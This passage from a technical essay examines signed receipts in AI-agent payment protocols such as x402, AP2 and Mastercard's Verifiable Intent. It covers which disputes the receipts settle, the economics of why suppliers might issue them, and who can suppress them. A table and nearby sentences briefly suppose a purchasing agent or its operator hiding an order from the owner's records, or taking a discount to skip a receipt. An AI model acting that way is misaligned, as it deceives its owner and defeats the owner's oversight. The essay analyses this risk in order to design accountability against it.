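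The caller's signature adds verification only if the caller checks the record before signing. Xkumakichi recommends that the caller confirm that the record names it correctly and matches a job it delegated, for example by hashing the original order again. The signature does not necessarily mean that the caller saw the result.

Later versions of the draft make more modest claims. In version 02, of 19 June 2026, xkumakichi withdrew a statement that the second signature prevents one party from inventing a record alone. Version 03, of 2 July, says that two valid signatures tie both parties to the same record but do not show that it is true, since the signers may be colluding. Signers that share an operator or a key-management system do not count as two independent observers. A vendor that runs both the planning software and the purchasing agent could therefore provide both signatures on a receipt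 for 400 pumps, and the manufacturer would still have only the vendor's word for the order.

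## What do the receipts in agent payment protocols prove?

Payments already come with signatures from both sides, because the payer has to authorise the transfer and the seller or its payment processor usually confirms it. Several protocols now build these signatures into purchases by AI agents. The most widely used is x402, which lets software pay for a single web request, such as one page of data or one call to a tool.

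*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain in the study, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents. About 85% of the payments stayed within one wallet or a group of linked wallets. Of the 910 web hosts in the main catalogue of paid services, 474 still asked for payment when the researchers tried them. The study did not count signed receipts, which are optional in x402 and don't appear on the blockchain.

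### From the offer to the receipt

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a test report on the pumps before it orders any, and a data service sells the report for $2. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an extension that signs both the service's price and its confirmation. With the extension switched on, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the report from its web address.
2. The service replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and a signed offer.
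3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer $2 in a stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, and the agent sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, which handles payments for the service, checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain.
5. The service returns the report with status code 200, which means success, and puts a signed receipt in a header of the response.

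The service signs these fields:

| Field | Offer (402 response) | Receipt (200 response) |
|---|---|---|
| Web address of the report | Yes | Yes |
| Blockchain network | Yes | Yes |
| Payment scheme | Yes | No |
| Amount | Yes | No |
| Service's payment address | Yes | No |
| Payer's wallet address | No | Yes |
| Time | Expiry, five minutes ahead by default | Time of issue |
| Transaction identifier | No | Optional, off by default |
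| Hash of the report | No | No |

According to x402, offers prove that the service committed to certain terms, and receipts "prove delivery". The claim about offers is sound, but the one about receipts is too strong, because the extension signs a receipt automatically whenever the server returns status 200 after a successful payment. The service would sign the same receipt for the right report, an outdated one or an empty file. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) makes the more careful general claim that verifying a receipt authenticates the receiver's assertion but does not establish delivery or successful execution.

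### What the missing fields cost

For the $2 report, the offer supplies the missing amount. It would not do so under *upto*, another x402 scheme. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains that under *upto* the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual usage. The blockchain would show how much the service received, but neither the offer nor the receipt would show how much the agent had used. This is a minor problem for now, because Ling and colleagues found almost no use of *upto*.

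x402 leaves out the transaction identifier for privacy. But the receipt still contains the payer's wallet address, the network and the time, and anyone can look up that wallet's transfers on a public blockchain. If the agent made only one payment that hour, leaving out the identifier hides nothing. If it bought 30 reports from the same service at $2 each, an outsider can't tell which payment belongs to which receipt, and neither can an arbitrator. The response header also carries a settlement reference from the facilitator, but by default the service's signature on the receipt does not cover it.

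The receipt does not refer to a particular offer either. The extension's check compares the web address and network in the offer and the receipt, confirms that the payer is one of the client's wallets, and by default requires the receipt to be less than an hour old. If the agent buys the same report twice within an hour, the first receipt will pass this check for both purchases. An auditor should therefore count each receipt only once, as in the ledger comparison by Dai and colleagues.

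The service sends the receipt to the agent and does not submit it to a log. A client can attach the receipt to a public review, but a vendor running the agent can discard it. The public blockchain holds only the payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the web request leaves no marker on the blockchain, so an x402 payment looks like any other authorised transfer of the same kind.

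An arbitrator also has to establish whose key signed the receipt. The service can list its keys in a file on its own website, but x402 warns that a key may no longer be there when someone checks. A manufacturer that expects to rely on receipts should therefore have an independent party record the file at the time of purchase.

### Which disputes the records can settle

Suppose the manufacturer has kept the offer and the receipt, and can find the payment on the blockchain. The three records settle some disputes about the report and not others:

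| Dispute | What the records show |
|---|---|
| The service says the price was $5 | The service signed an offer of $2 |
| The service says the agent never paid | The agent's wallet sent $2 to the address in the offer |
| The service says the payment was for another report | The receipt settles this if it includes the transaction identifier; otherwise it depends on whether any other purchase fits the payment |
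| The service says it never handled the request | The service signed a receipt for a successful response |
| The agent paid but received nothing | The payment went through; the missing receipt proves little, because the agent's side could have discarded it |
| The agent received the wrong report | Nothing identifies the contents of the report |
| The manufacturer never wanted the report | The records show which wallet paid, but not who gave the instruction |

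The records are best at proving that the agent paid, which is the point least likely to be disputed. A service that waits for the money before releasing a report has little reason to deny the payment later. The buyer is more likely to complain that the report was unsatisfactory or never arrived. An ordinary x402 payment cannot be reversed, and *Agentic Settlement Protocol* points out that the money is not placed on a hold that expires if the seller fails to deliver. A refund is a separate payment that the buyer has to persuade the service to make.

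Adding a hash of the response to the receipt would settle the dispute over the wrong report, as long as the agent's side kept the file it received for comparison. Sello and Signet already include such a hash, and a service could also sign the whole web response under the HTTP standard by Backman and colleagues. A signed hash would still not prove that the file reached the agent, because the service could sign the response and then fail to send it.

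### Proposals to bind the request and prove the payment

A web address does not always identify what the agent asked for. If the agent pays for a search and sends a list of 12 pump models in the body of the request, neither the offer nor the receipt covers the list. In April 2026, *draft: operation-binding companion extension and TS prototype* (ayushozha, 2026) proposed an additional x402 extension to fix this. The server would hash the method, the address and any inputs it had chosen to bind, along with other details of the operation, and sign a receipt containing the hash. But if the server left out the body, the hash would be the same for any list of pumps.

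A reviewer compared the prototype with another program that followed the same formatting standard. Their hashes differed for two of eight test requests because the prototype wrote line breaks and tabs in a non-standard way. In a dispute, such a fault could make a genuine receipt look false. Ayushozha corrected the fault, but the proposal was still a draft. It did not connect automatically to the payment process and supported only JSON request bodies. The maintainers must approve an extension before it joins the official software, and x402's *Extensions Overview* did not list this one in June 2026. Even if they adopt it, the hash would not identify the report that the service returned, because it covers the request.

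Vauban Research's *x402 STARK Receipt Format Extension* (2026) deals with proof of payment instead. Vauban argues that an auditor currently has to ask the facilitator to confirm the amount, currency and payer, and that receipts should let the auditor check these offline. But if the payment was made on a public blockchain, an auditor who knows the transaction identifier can already look up the transfer without the facilitator's help. An offline proof would be more useful if the auditor had no access to the blockchain or the payer wanted to keep the amount private.

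The proposal offers three formats:

- A proof of about 100 kilobytes shows that the payment met its conditions without revealing the amount or the payer.
- A receipt of about 3.3 kilobytes carries two signatures, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers.
- A receipt of about 0.5 kilobytes carries one conventional signature.

The largest is over 200 times the size of a Sello receipt, which is a lot of data for a payment of a few cents. All three can include a hash that links the payment to a task. In Vauban's format, that hash covers the type of action, the agent, the scope and the time, but not the result. The facilitator issues the receipt, so even the strongest proof is evidence about the payment, not the report.

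Vauban's Internet-Draft is an individual submission, not the product of an IETF working group. On 28 May 2026, *x402 Cryptographic Receipts* (Serafini, 2026) merged it with two related drafts and added a way to record payments on another blockchain, Starknet. The merged draft reached the IETF's separate route for independent submissions, and its stated expiry date is 29 November 2026. The June list of x402 extensions did not include these receipt formats either.

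### AP2 and the supplier's signed checkout

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, covers larger purchases and records more of what each party agreed to. It can work with cards or use x402 to move the money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, will continue the standardisation. In AP2, a *mandate* is a signed authorisation for an agent's purchase. If the manufacturer lets its agent buy the pumps unattended, the order goes through these steps:

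1. The manufacturer signs open mandates, which set limits such as 40 pumps of an approved model and a maximum price.
2. The supplier signs a checkout, an itemised order for 40 pumps with the total price.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate, which contains the supplier's signed checkout, and a closed Payment Mandate, which contains the amount and a hash of the checkout.
4. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate against the manufacturer's limits and its own checkout, and starts the payment. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate.
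5. The supplier signs a Checkout Receipt, and the processor signs a Payment Receipt.

If a person is present to approve the final order, the person's signature replaces the agent's in step 3 and the open mandates are unnecessary.

According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the supplier's receipt gives the status, the issuer, the time, a hash of the closed mandate and, if the order succeeded, an order number. The processor's receipt is similar, but AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds a payment number and optional confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. Neither receipt contains the quantity or the amount. An arbitrator finds those by matching the hash in each receipt to the corresponding mandate, so the parties have to keep the mandates as well. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* requires them to store the mandates in their original encoded form so that the hashes still match.

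With both mandates and both receipts, the manufacturer would be in a strong position in the original pump dispute. If 60 pumps arrived with an invoice for 60, the manufacturer could produce a checkout for 40 signed by the supplier. The agent would have signed a mandate containing that checkout, and the supplier would have signed a receipt for the mandate. If the agent had accepted a checkout for 60, the manufacturer's open mandate would show that the supplier should have rejected it. An x402 receipt would show only that the wallet had paid for a request to the supplier's ordering address.

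The evidence of what the manufacturer wanted is weaker. The agent writes the limits, and the manufacturer approves them on a screen that AP2 requires to run without a language model. If the agent wrongly wrote 400 and a hurried employee approved it, every later signature would still be valid. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) observes that mandates and receipts are strong evidence for the facts signed in them but do not show that the cart matched the person's request.

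The company that provides the agent may sign the open mandate with its own key instead of the manufacturer's. AP2 calls this the Trusted Agent Provider model. The supplier would then have evidence that a provider it trusts had vouched for the purchase, but the manufacturer would again be relying on its vendor's word, this time about what the manufacturer had instructed.

AP2 also allows one organisation to play several roles. A supplier that processes its own payments would sign both receipts, so the Payment Receipt would not be independent evidence that the money had moved. The manufacturer would need records from its bank or the card network to confirm that independently.

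The protocol does not send any of these documents to a transparency log. The supplier returns the Checkout Receipt to the agent. The processor returns the Payment Receipt to the agent, to the credential provider (the organisation that supplied the payment details) and sometimes to the card network. The manufacturer may therefore be able to get a lost Checkout Receipt only from the agent or the supplier, but it has more places to look for a lost Payment Receipt. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves rules on retention and retrieval out of scope, although it notes that an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would have "substantial utility".

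### Mastercard's record of the buyer's instructions

Card networks are developing their own signed records. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a draft specification with up to three layers of signatures. A credential provider signs a statement that links the cardholder's identity to a key on the cardholder's device. The cardholder then uses that key to sign either a final purchase or a set of limits. If the cardholder set only limits, the agent signs the final purchase in two parts. It sends the payment details to the card network and the checkout to the merchant. Both parts contain the same hash, so an auditor can match them later.

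This resembles the buyer's half of AP2. The three signers are the credential provider, the cardholder and the agent, and Mastercard's outline has no signed receipt from the merchant or its processor:

| Record | AP2 | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|
| User's mandate | Signed by the user, or by the agent's provider on the user's behalf; the agent also signs if the user is absent | Signed by the user; the agent also signs if the user has only set limits |
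| Merchant's confirmation | Checkout and Checkout Receipt, signed by the merchant | No receipt specified |
| Processor's confirmation | Payment Receipt, signed by the processor | No receipt specified |
| Entry in a transparency log | None specified | None specified |

Mastercard writes on its product page for *Verifiable Intent* that the system records the interaction between agent and merchant and gives all parties "a clear audit trail" in a dispute, but the specification puts dispute resolution out of scope. Verifiable Intent would help a supplier prove that the manufacturer had authorised 40 pumps, and help a card network reject a payment above the limit. The manufacturer would need something else to prove that the supplier had confirmed the order. Mastercard designed the format to work with different payment protocols, so a merchant could issue AP2's receipts alongside it.

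### Evidence of payment and evidence of delivery

A payment processor can see that money moved, but it can't normally see whether the seller delivered anything. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026), a survey of payment designs, therefore treats proof of payment and the link between payment and service as separate problems. In its tests of the official x402 software, *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) separately records the transfer, the work the service did, and the arrival of the response. A service could be paid without doing the work, or it could do the work but its response could be lost in transit.

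One of these events can happen without the others even when everyone follows the protocol. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled x402, AP2 and two other protocols in Tamarin, a program that looks for sequences of messages that violate a stated security property, such as the requirement that a service deliver an item only if the buyer has already paid for it. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or calibration problems and found 40 new ones, in which individually valid steps could produce an inconsistent result. They found the new problems in models of the specifications and checked ten representative ones against software, data formats or detailed traces, so the 40 problems are not necessarily working attacks.

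*A402* (2026) points out that in x402, a service may do the work before the payment is final and never get paid, while a dishonest service can take the money and withhold the result. It proposes making the payment depend on the result, which would also give services a reason to produce evidence of their work.

Payment and delivery of a digital report are usually seconds apart, and a single signed response could cover both the transaction identifier and the file. Pumps take weeks to deliver. The supplier signs its Checkout Receipt when it accepts the order, and the processor signs the Payment Receipt when the payment succeeds. If only 30 of the 40 pumps arrive, both receipts are still genuine, and the manufacturer has to prove the shortage with the carrier's delivery record and its own warehouse count.

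## Why would a service issue receipts?

A service that signs a receipt gives its customer evidence that could be used against it, and often gets little evidence in return. This imbalance is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of the software. When Figuera asked in May 2026 why any service would issue Sello receipts, the answer was "they wouldn't", because no law required receipts and no customer was asking for them.

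### What a receipt costs the supplier and what it saves

Signing a receipt takes less than a millisecond, but looking after the key takes more effort. A developer can follow x402's instructions to switch on receipts without changing the rest of the service, using a private key stored in the server's settings. According to the instructions, this setup is only for testing, because such keys can leak through logs and crash reports. A live service needs a separate signing key, preferably kept in secure hardware or with a company that manages keys. It also has to publish the public key and respond if someone steals the private one.

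Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces a firm's future income, and the order volumes that a public log reveals are an example. A receipt can also prove the supplier's mistake if the supplier confirms 40 pumps but ships 60.

A receipt may help a supplier defeat a false claim, and some customers may prefer suppliers that sign. x402 suggests that customers attach receipts to public reviews, like the "Verified Purchase" label on shopping sites. This would help a good supplier but also make bad reviews more credible. x402 says signed receipts should attract new clients, but gives no figures.

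The supplier gains from issuing receipts if:

```
b + d × [ q × W − (1 − q) × L ]  >  c
```

The terms are all averages for one supplier:

- *b* is the extra profit per order from customers who prefer or require receipts;
- *d* is the share of orders that lead to a dispute over what the parties agreed;
- *q* is the share of those disputes in which the supplier is right;
- *W* is what a receipt saves the supplier in a dispute when it is right;
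- *L* is what a receipt costs the supplier in a dispute when it is wrong;
- *c* is the cost of issuing receipts, per order, including any harm from disclosure.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each year, a supplier takes 20,000 orders and spends $30,000 on receipts, so *c* is $1.50. One order in 100 leads to a dispute, with $2,000 at stake. Without receipts, the supplier wins half its disputes, whether or not it is right.

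Suppose first that each receipt includes the order signed by the buyer's agent, and that the side in the right then wins 90% of the time. The receipt raises the supplier's chance of winning by 40 percentage points when the supplier is right and lowers it by 40 when the supplier is wrong, so *W* and *L* are both $800. A careful supplier, right in 90% of its disputes, gains 0.01 × (0.9 × $800 − 0.1 × $800), or $6.40 per order. A careless supplier, right in 40%, loses $1.60 per order.

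Now suppose that only the supplier signs, as in Sello. The receipt is just as damaging when the supplier is wrong, so *L* is still $800. But when the supplier is right, all it has is its own statement. An arbitrator might give that some weight because the log time shows that the supplier made the statement before the dispute began. If this raises the supplier's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, *W* is only $200. After subtracting the $1.50, and before counting any extra sales, the results per order are:

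| Type of receipt | Careful supplier (right in 90% of disputes) | Careless supplier (right in 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by the supplier alone | −$0.50 | −$5.50 |
| Includes the agent's signed order | +$4.90 | −$3.10 |

A supplier would have to be right in more than 95% of its disputes to benefit overall from receipts that only it signs, but about 60% would be enough if the agent signed them too. It is therefore easier to persuade suppliers to adopt designs in which both sides sign, such as Mih's and Signet, than to adopt Sello, even though those designs require more of the buyer.

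The results depend heavily on order size. The average x402 payment is about 32 cents. At the same dispute rate, a careful supplier would gain about a tenth of a cent per payment and need roughly 29 million payments a year to recover $30,000. For payments this small, receipts are worth issuing only if they cost almost nothing to issue or bring in new customers.

The dispute rate may also change once a supplier starts signing receipts. Some buyers would stop making false claims that a receipt could disprove, while others would discover mistakes they had missed. A careless supplier might use its own receipts to find out why it ships the wrong quantity, and then make fewer mistakes.

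In the example, a premium of $1 per order would persuade the careful supplier to sign but not the careless one. Buyers could then treat a supplier's willingness to sign as evidence of its quality.

### When silence starts to look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this kind of inference can push nearly every seller to disclose. Sellers with the best products prove their quality, and buyers lower their opinion of the rest. The best of the remaining sellers then have a reason to prove their quality too. Milgrom's later survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), describes a furnace salesman with a chart that shows one model costing less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would ask which comparisons the salesman had left out.

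Suppose five pump suppliers fill 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 91% of their orders correctly. Buyers can't tell the suppliers apart unless a supplier issues receipts, which buyers can compare with what arrives. Buyers will pay $1 more per order for each percentage point of accuracy they expect. Receipts cost nothing in this version.

1. If no supplier issues receipts, buyers expect 95% from all of them. The suppliers at 99% and 97% gain by issuing receipts.
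2. The three silent suppliers now average 93%, so the one at 95% gains by issuing them too.
3. The last two average 92%, so the supplier at 93% follows.
4. Only the supplier at 91% stays silent, and buyers know what its silence means.

For the argument to hold, buyers must know that every supplier can issue receipts, and must notice when one doesn't. The receipts must also be free and truthful, and everyone must interpret them the same way.

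If issuing receipts costs $1.50 per order, the process stops early. The supplier at 93% would gain only $1 by separating itself from the one at 91%, so both stay silent. At $2.50 per order, the supplier at 95% also stays silent. Buyers can't conclude that a silent supplier is the worst, because receipts may just cost it more than it would gain from them.

A firm's preferences about disclosure also depend on whether the reader is an investor or a tax authority, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) points out. A supplier might want buyers, but not tax inspectors, to see a log full of its receipts. According to the article, uncertainty about the audience alone does not keep firms silent, because some still expect to gain more from disclosure than others and will disclose first.

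A more serious problem arises when buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, a manager may not have the information, so investors can't assume the worst of a silent firm. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have no information.

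The equivalent for receipts is a supplier whose software can't sign them. Suppose there are many suppliers at each of the five levels of accuracy, and 80% at every level can't issue receipts. Even if receipts are free for the rest, those with 93% or 91% accuracy will stay silent, because most silent suppliers have no choice and buyers therefore expect about 94.7% accuracy from the silent group. If only 10% of suppliers at each level lacked the software, buyers would expect about 92.4% from the silent group, and suppliers at 93% that could issue receipts would do better to issue them.

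Hardly any service signs receipts in 2026, so a buyer learns almost nothing when a supplier doesn't offer them. The best suppliers could still gain by offering receipts first, but only if buyers notice and compare the receipts with deliveries. Other suppliers have little reason to follow until signing software is so common that they can't plausibly give the lack of it as their reason for not signing. Ready-made software such as x402's extension may therefore matter even to services that don't install it, because it makes that excuse less plausible.

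### A legal duty to acknowledge orders

Figuera proposes three routes to adoption, beginning with regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log automatically (Article 12) and the organisations that deploy them to keep records for six months (Article 26). Figuera calls Sello a natural way to meet these obligations and suggests that Sello or something like it would become compulsory if the European Commission specified a receipt format.

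These two duties are the weakest part of Figuera's case. Figuera describes them as concerning the AI system and the organisation that deploys it. In the pump example, both are on the buyer's side, and the supplier has only received an order. The manufacturer could satisfy a logging duty with its own logs, and neither duty would require the supplier to sign anything. A purchasing agent for pumps is also unlikely to count as high-risk.

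An older EU law, *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), does place a duty on the supplier. Article 11 requires member states to make online sellers acknowledge each order electronically and "without undue delay". The order and the acknowledgement each count as received once the addressee can access them. The buyer may be a person or a company, so a company that orders through software should qualify too. In principle, the supplier may already have to acknowledge an order placed by the manufacturer's agent.

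However, this duty is much lighter than a duty to issue receipts. The article doesn't require the supplier to sign the acknowledgement, log it or repeat the quantity. "We have received your order" would be enough. Businesses can agree to waive the duty, and a supplier could include that waiver in its standard terms. The duty also doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications". Two agents that negotiate a price by exchanging messages might fall under this exception, although the directive's preamble says that the exceptions should not become a way around the rules.

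Under European Union law, a seller of digital services can also acknowledge an order by providing the service online. The data service that sold the agent a $2 report could therefore meet its duty by sending the report, without a separate confirmation.

Lawmakers could turn this acknowledgement into a receipt by requiring the seller to include the order's contents and sign the result. They would also have to limit businesses' ability to opt out when dealing with each other, since most purchasing agents work for businesses. The directive is a useful precedent because it applies to ordinary sellers, whether or not the buyer uses AI. It also shows that a duty to respond can produce little evidence if the law doesn't specify what the response must contain.

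### Making money depend on the receipt

Figuera's second route is to pay services only if they issue receipts. In the inequality, *b* would become the whole profit on the order. Even the careless supplier in the example would accept a loss of $5.50 to make a $200 profit on an order of pumps.

Figuera expects adoption to be automatic under such a rule, but someone would have to impose it. Browser makers could enforce Certificate Transparency because websites had no other way to reach the browsers' users. A payment processor, however, loses a fee each time it refuses a payment, and the supplier may be able to switch to another processor. Suppliers might also put as little information in receipts as the processor would accept, so the processor would have to specify the contents, including the quantity and price.

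Signed receipts have made the most progress in payments. A merchant might adopt AP2 to reach customers who shop through agents, and would then issue receipts even if it had no interest in evidence. In x402, the receipt follows the payment, so a facilitator could make payment depend on the receipt only by holding the money until the service had signed.

Value added tax (VAT) has long tied receipts to money. In Chile, a firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its costs, and needs its suppliers' receipts to deduct those costs. A receipt for $10,000 of pumps saves the buyer $1,900 in tax, while declaring the sale adds $1,900 to the supplier's bill. So the buyer has a strong reason to insist on a receipt, which the supplier might prefer not to write. Consumers don't have this reason because they can't deduct anything.

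*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether these receipts make firms more honest through two experiments with the Chilean tax authority. In the first, the authority sent letters in two waves to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them. A control group of 306,605 firms received no letter. After the first wave, the median VAT payment rose by about 12%. A letter about new features on the authority's website had no such effect, so the threat of an audit probably caused the increase.

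The letters had little effect on sales that already came with a receipt. Pomeranz looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to businesses and to consumers, and measured how many declared more than in the same month a year earlier:

| Type of sale | Increase caused by the letter, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| To consumers | 1.33 |
| To other businesses | 0.12 (not statistically significant) |

Pomeranz concludes that the firms were already more honest about their sales to businesses because they knew the buyers had receipts. Both figures come from the same firms, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the gap. However, the experiment randomized the letters, not the receipts, and the two kinds of sales may differ in other ways.

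The second experiment involved 5,600 very small firms that the authority suspected of evasion. Half of them received notice of a coming audit. Among their suppliers, the share that declared more VAT than a year earlier rose by 4.28 percentage points, while their customers showed no significant change. This fits the theory that a firm expecting an audit starts demanding proper receipts, so its suppliers have to declare the sales. Partly because of an earthquake, the authority audited only about 27% of the 5,600 firms, and the result covers the trading partners of the audited firms.

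The suspected firms had been subject to VAT all along, and the right to deduct costs had not kept them honest. They began to change when they expected someone to compare the records. Pomeranz therefore says it is misleading to describe VAT as "self-enforcing", as is usually done. It follows that a service will take little care over agent receipts that nobody checks.

The experiments measured the tax firms declared, not how many receipts they issued. The tax authority could also audit and punish both sides, while a manufacturer can usually examine only its own records. The comparison is most useful for showing that a buyer who loses money without a receipt should be the one to demand it.

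A manufacturer could create a similar incentive itself by refusing to pay any invoice that did not match a signed receipt for the same order. The supplier would then need to sign receipts to get paid, and would soon complain if one went missing between its service and the manufacturer's accounts department. Unlike Figuera's version, this needs no agreement among payment processors. It would work best for a large customer that pays after delivery, and a small buyer that pays in advance would have little leverage.

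### Rewarding buyers who ask for receipts

Figuera's third route is a "trust premium", a higher price that owners pay to services that issue receipts. Figuera expects progress to be slow, because owners would first have to understand the receipts and value them. The careful supplier in the example needs only 50 cents per order, on orders worth thousands. But most of the benefit comes in the rare order that goes wrong, and buyers may not think about that when comparing prices.

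Shoppers also had little interest in tax receipts until the Brazilian state of São Paulo began paying them to ask for one. Its programme, Nota Fiscal Paulista, started in October 2007. A shopper gives the cashier a taxpayer number, the shop reports the receipt to the tax authority, and the state returns to shoppers up to 30% of the VAT that the shop pays, or about 1% of the purchase price. Since December 2008 the state has also run a monthly lottery, with one ticket for every $50 spent. Shoppers can check on a website which receipts the shops have reported, and can complain about any that are missing or wrong.

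*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) compared the sales reported by retailers, which sell mostly to consumers, with those reported by wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. Over the next four years, the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21%. This estimate is probably low, because some shoppers also asked wholesalers for receipts. Retailers also reported higher costs, which offset part of the gain, but tax revenue net of the rewards still rose by 9.3%.

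A small number of active checkers seems to have been enough to influence shops. About 13 million people had opened accounts by the end of 2011, but only about 135,000, or 1%, had filed a complaint. Firms reported 7% more receipts and 3% more revenue after the first complaint against them. If suppliers behaved the same way, a few owners who compared receipts with deliveries could make suppliers more careful with everyone's orders.

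The study can't show how much of the 21% came from the rewards alone, because the state introduced rebates, lotteries, the website and a way to file complaints within about 14 months, along with electronic reporting of individual receipts. Naritomi argues that electronic reporting would have changed little without the rewards, because firms could have kept reporting only the sales in their official books. The main result also concerns reported revenue, not the number of receipts shops gave out.

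Some of the programme's methods, such as its lottery, would not work on software. People who won as little as $5 in the lottery asked for more receipts for at least six months afterward than people who had the same odds and won nothing. A purchasing agent needs no lottery, because its owner can instruct it to request a receipt for every order. But a receipt scheme for agents would not produce the extra tax revenue that let São Paulo pay for its rewards, so buyers or suppliers would have to cover the cost.

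A shop could also offer a discount to customers who give up their receipts. Naritomi explains in *Incentivizing consumers against tax evasion* that this is possible because the customer's reward is smaller than the tax. On a $100 purchase, a typical shop pays about $4 in tax and the customer gets about $1 back, so both gain if the shop takes $2 off the price and hides the sale. But the shop would have to make this offer to many strangers, any of whom might report it. The programme had more effect on businesses with many customers and small sales, as expected if the risk of being reported deters shops.

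A pump supplier could offer 1% off any order without a receipt, and an agent told to find the lowest price would accept. The supplier may have only a few dozen regular customers, which makes such an arrangement easier to keep quiet. An owner can prevent this by telling the agent to treat the receipt as part of the purchase. If the owner doesn't trust the operator to follow that instruction, the accounts department would have to enforce the requirement when the invoice arrives.

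## Who can suppress a receipt, and can its absence be detected?

Suppose the manufacturer searches the log for its agent's March orders and finds 19 receipts. The agent may have placed only 19 orders, or it may have placed a 20th whose receipt never reached the log or was left out of the search results. The 19 receipts would pass every check either way. Sello does not provide what Figuera calls set completeness, the assurance that no receipt is missing.

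### From the request to the search result

A receipt can disappear at any of these steps:

| Step | Who could stop the receipt | Why they might | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses where to order | The agent or its operator | To keep the order out of the owner's records, or to get a lower price | Hardly any supplier offers receipts |
| The supplier writes and signs the receipt | The supplier | To avoid creating evidence against itself | Its signing software failed |
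| The supplier sends the receipt to the agent | The operator | To hide a mistake or an unauthorised order | The connection dropped |
| The supplier submits the receipt to a log | The supplier, or a log operator that refuses the entry | To hide an error, or to keep order volumes private | The submission is late or failed |
| The log answers the owner's search | The log's operator, or whoever runs its search index | Pressure or payment from one of the parties | The index is incomplete |
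| The owner collects the results | Nobody | None | The owner searched the wrong log or lacked a token |

Figuera considers the first step the most fundamental weakness. An agent that calls no services leaves an empty log, which looks the same as the log of an agent that did nothing. Some actions have no counterparty. If an agent deletes files on its operator's machine, for example, no outside party can sign a receipt.

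An operator can discard the x402 or AP2 receipt that its agent gets, but not a Sello receipt that the supplier has logged. However, a Sello supplier can answer the agent first and log the receipt later. If it notices in the meantime that it confirmed the wrong quantity, it could choose not to log the receipt. If it had to return the signed receipt with its answer, it would have less time to work out which receipts might hurt it.

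The operator and the supplier seldom want the same receipt to disappear. If the agent exceeded its limit and the supplier delivered correctly, the operator may want the receipt gone, but the supplier wants to keep it as proof. If the supplier confirmed 40 pumps and shipped 60, it is the supplier who benefits from losing the receipt. Sending one copy to the agent and another to a log therefore protects the owner against either of them acting alone. It does not help when both gain from having no receipt, as when the supplier gives a discount for an order without one. The owner would then need a record from someone outside the deal, such as a bank or a carrier.

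Even the owner's software can lose a receipt, by treating it as a duplicate. Figuera has owners merge receipts that share a service key, token, action type and hashes and fall within the same second, to stop a service from inflating the record by signing an old event again. If an agent placed two identical orders in one second, and the supplier's confirmations had no order numbers, the owner would count only one.

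### Why somebody has to sign last

Designs in which both sides sign create another opportunity for suppression. Schunter (2000), in *Optimistic Fair Exchange*, gives the example of Alice, who wants a receipt for delivering a file, and Bob, who will sign the receipt only if he gets the file. If Alice sends the file first, Bob can keep it without signing, and if Bob signs first, Alice can keep the receipt without sending the file.

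For the pumps, the agent might sign an order for 40 at $500 each, valid until Friday. The supplier can then wait to see how prices move. It can ignore the order if another buyer offers $600 on Thursday, or countersign if the market price falls to $400. The manufacturer is committed until Friday without a signature from the supplier. If the supplier signed first, the manufacturer would have the same advantage.

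No fixed sequence of messages between the two parties can solve this problem. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, recount the original argument, by Even and Yacobi. It concerns deterministic protocols, which leave nothing to chance, and it assumes that a party's evidence is worthless until a particular message arrives and complete afterward. The reasoning is short:

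1. At the start, neither side has complete evidence of the other's commitment. At the end of a successful exchange, both do.
2. Each message goes to only one side, so the two sides cannot complete their evidence with the same message.
3. At some point, therefore, one side has complete evidence and the other does not.
4. The side with the evidence can stop there.

Adding another acknowledgment does not help, because it becomes the new last message and its sender can withhold it. An arbitrator also cannot fix the problem by accepting evidence without the last message, because that message would then be unnecessary and one side could withhold the message before it.

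Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange is impossible without an identified process that everyone trusts in advance.

Even and colleagues got around the result by using chance and releasing the evidence gradually. Each side prepares several pairs of secrets, and anyone who knows both secrets in any one pair has that side's signature. Each side first receives one secret from each of the other's pairs through oblivious transfer, which hides from the sender which secret was received. The two sides then take turns revealing one more bit of every secret. To cheat undetected, a party would have to send false bits for at least one secret in every pair, and each time avoid the secret the other side already knows. With 20 pairs, the chance of succeeding is about one in a million.

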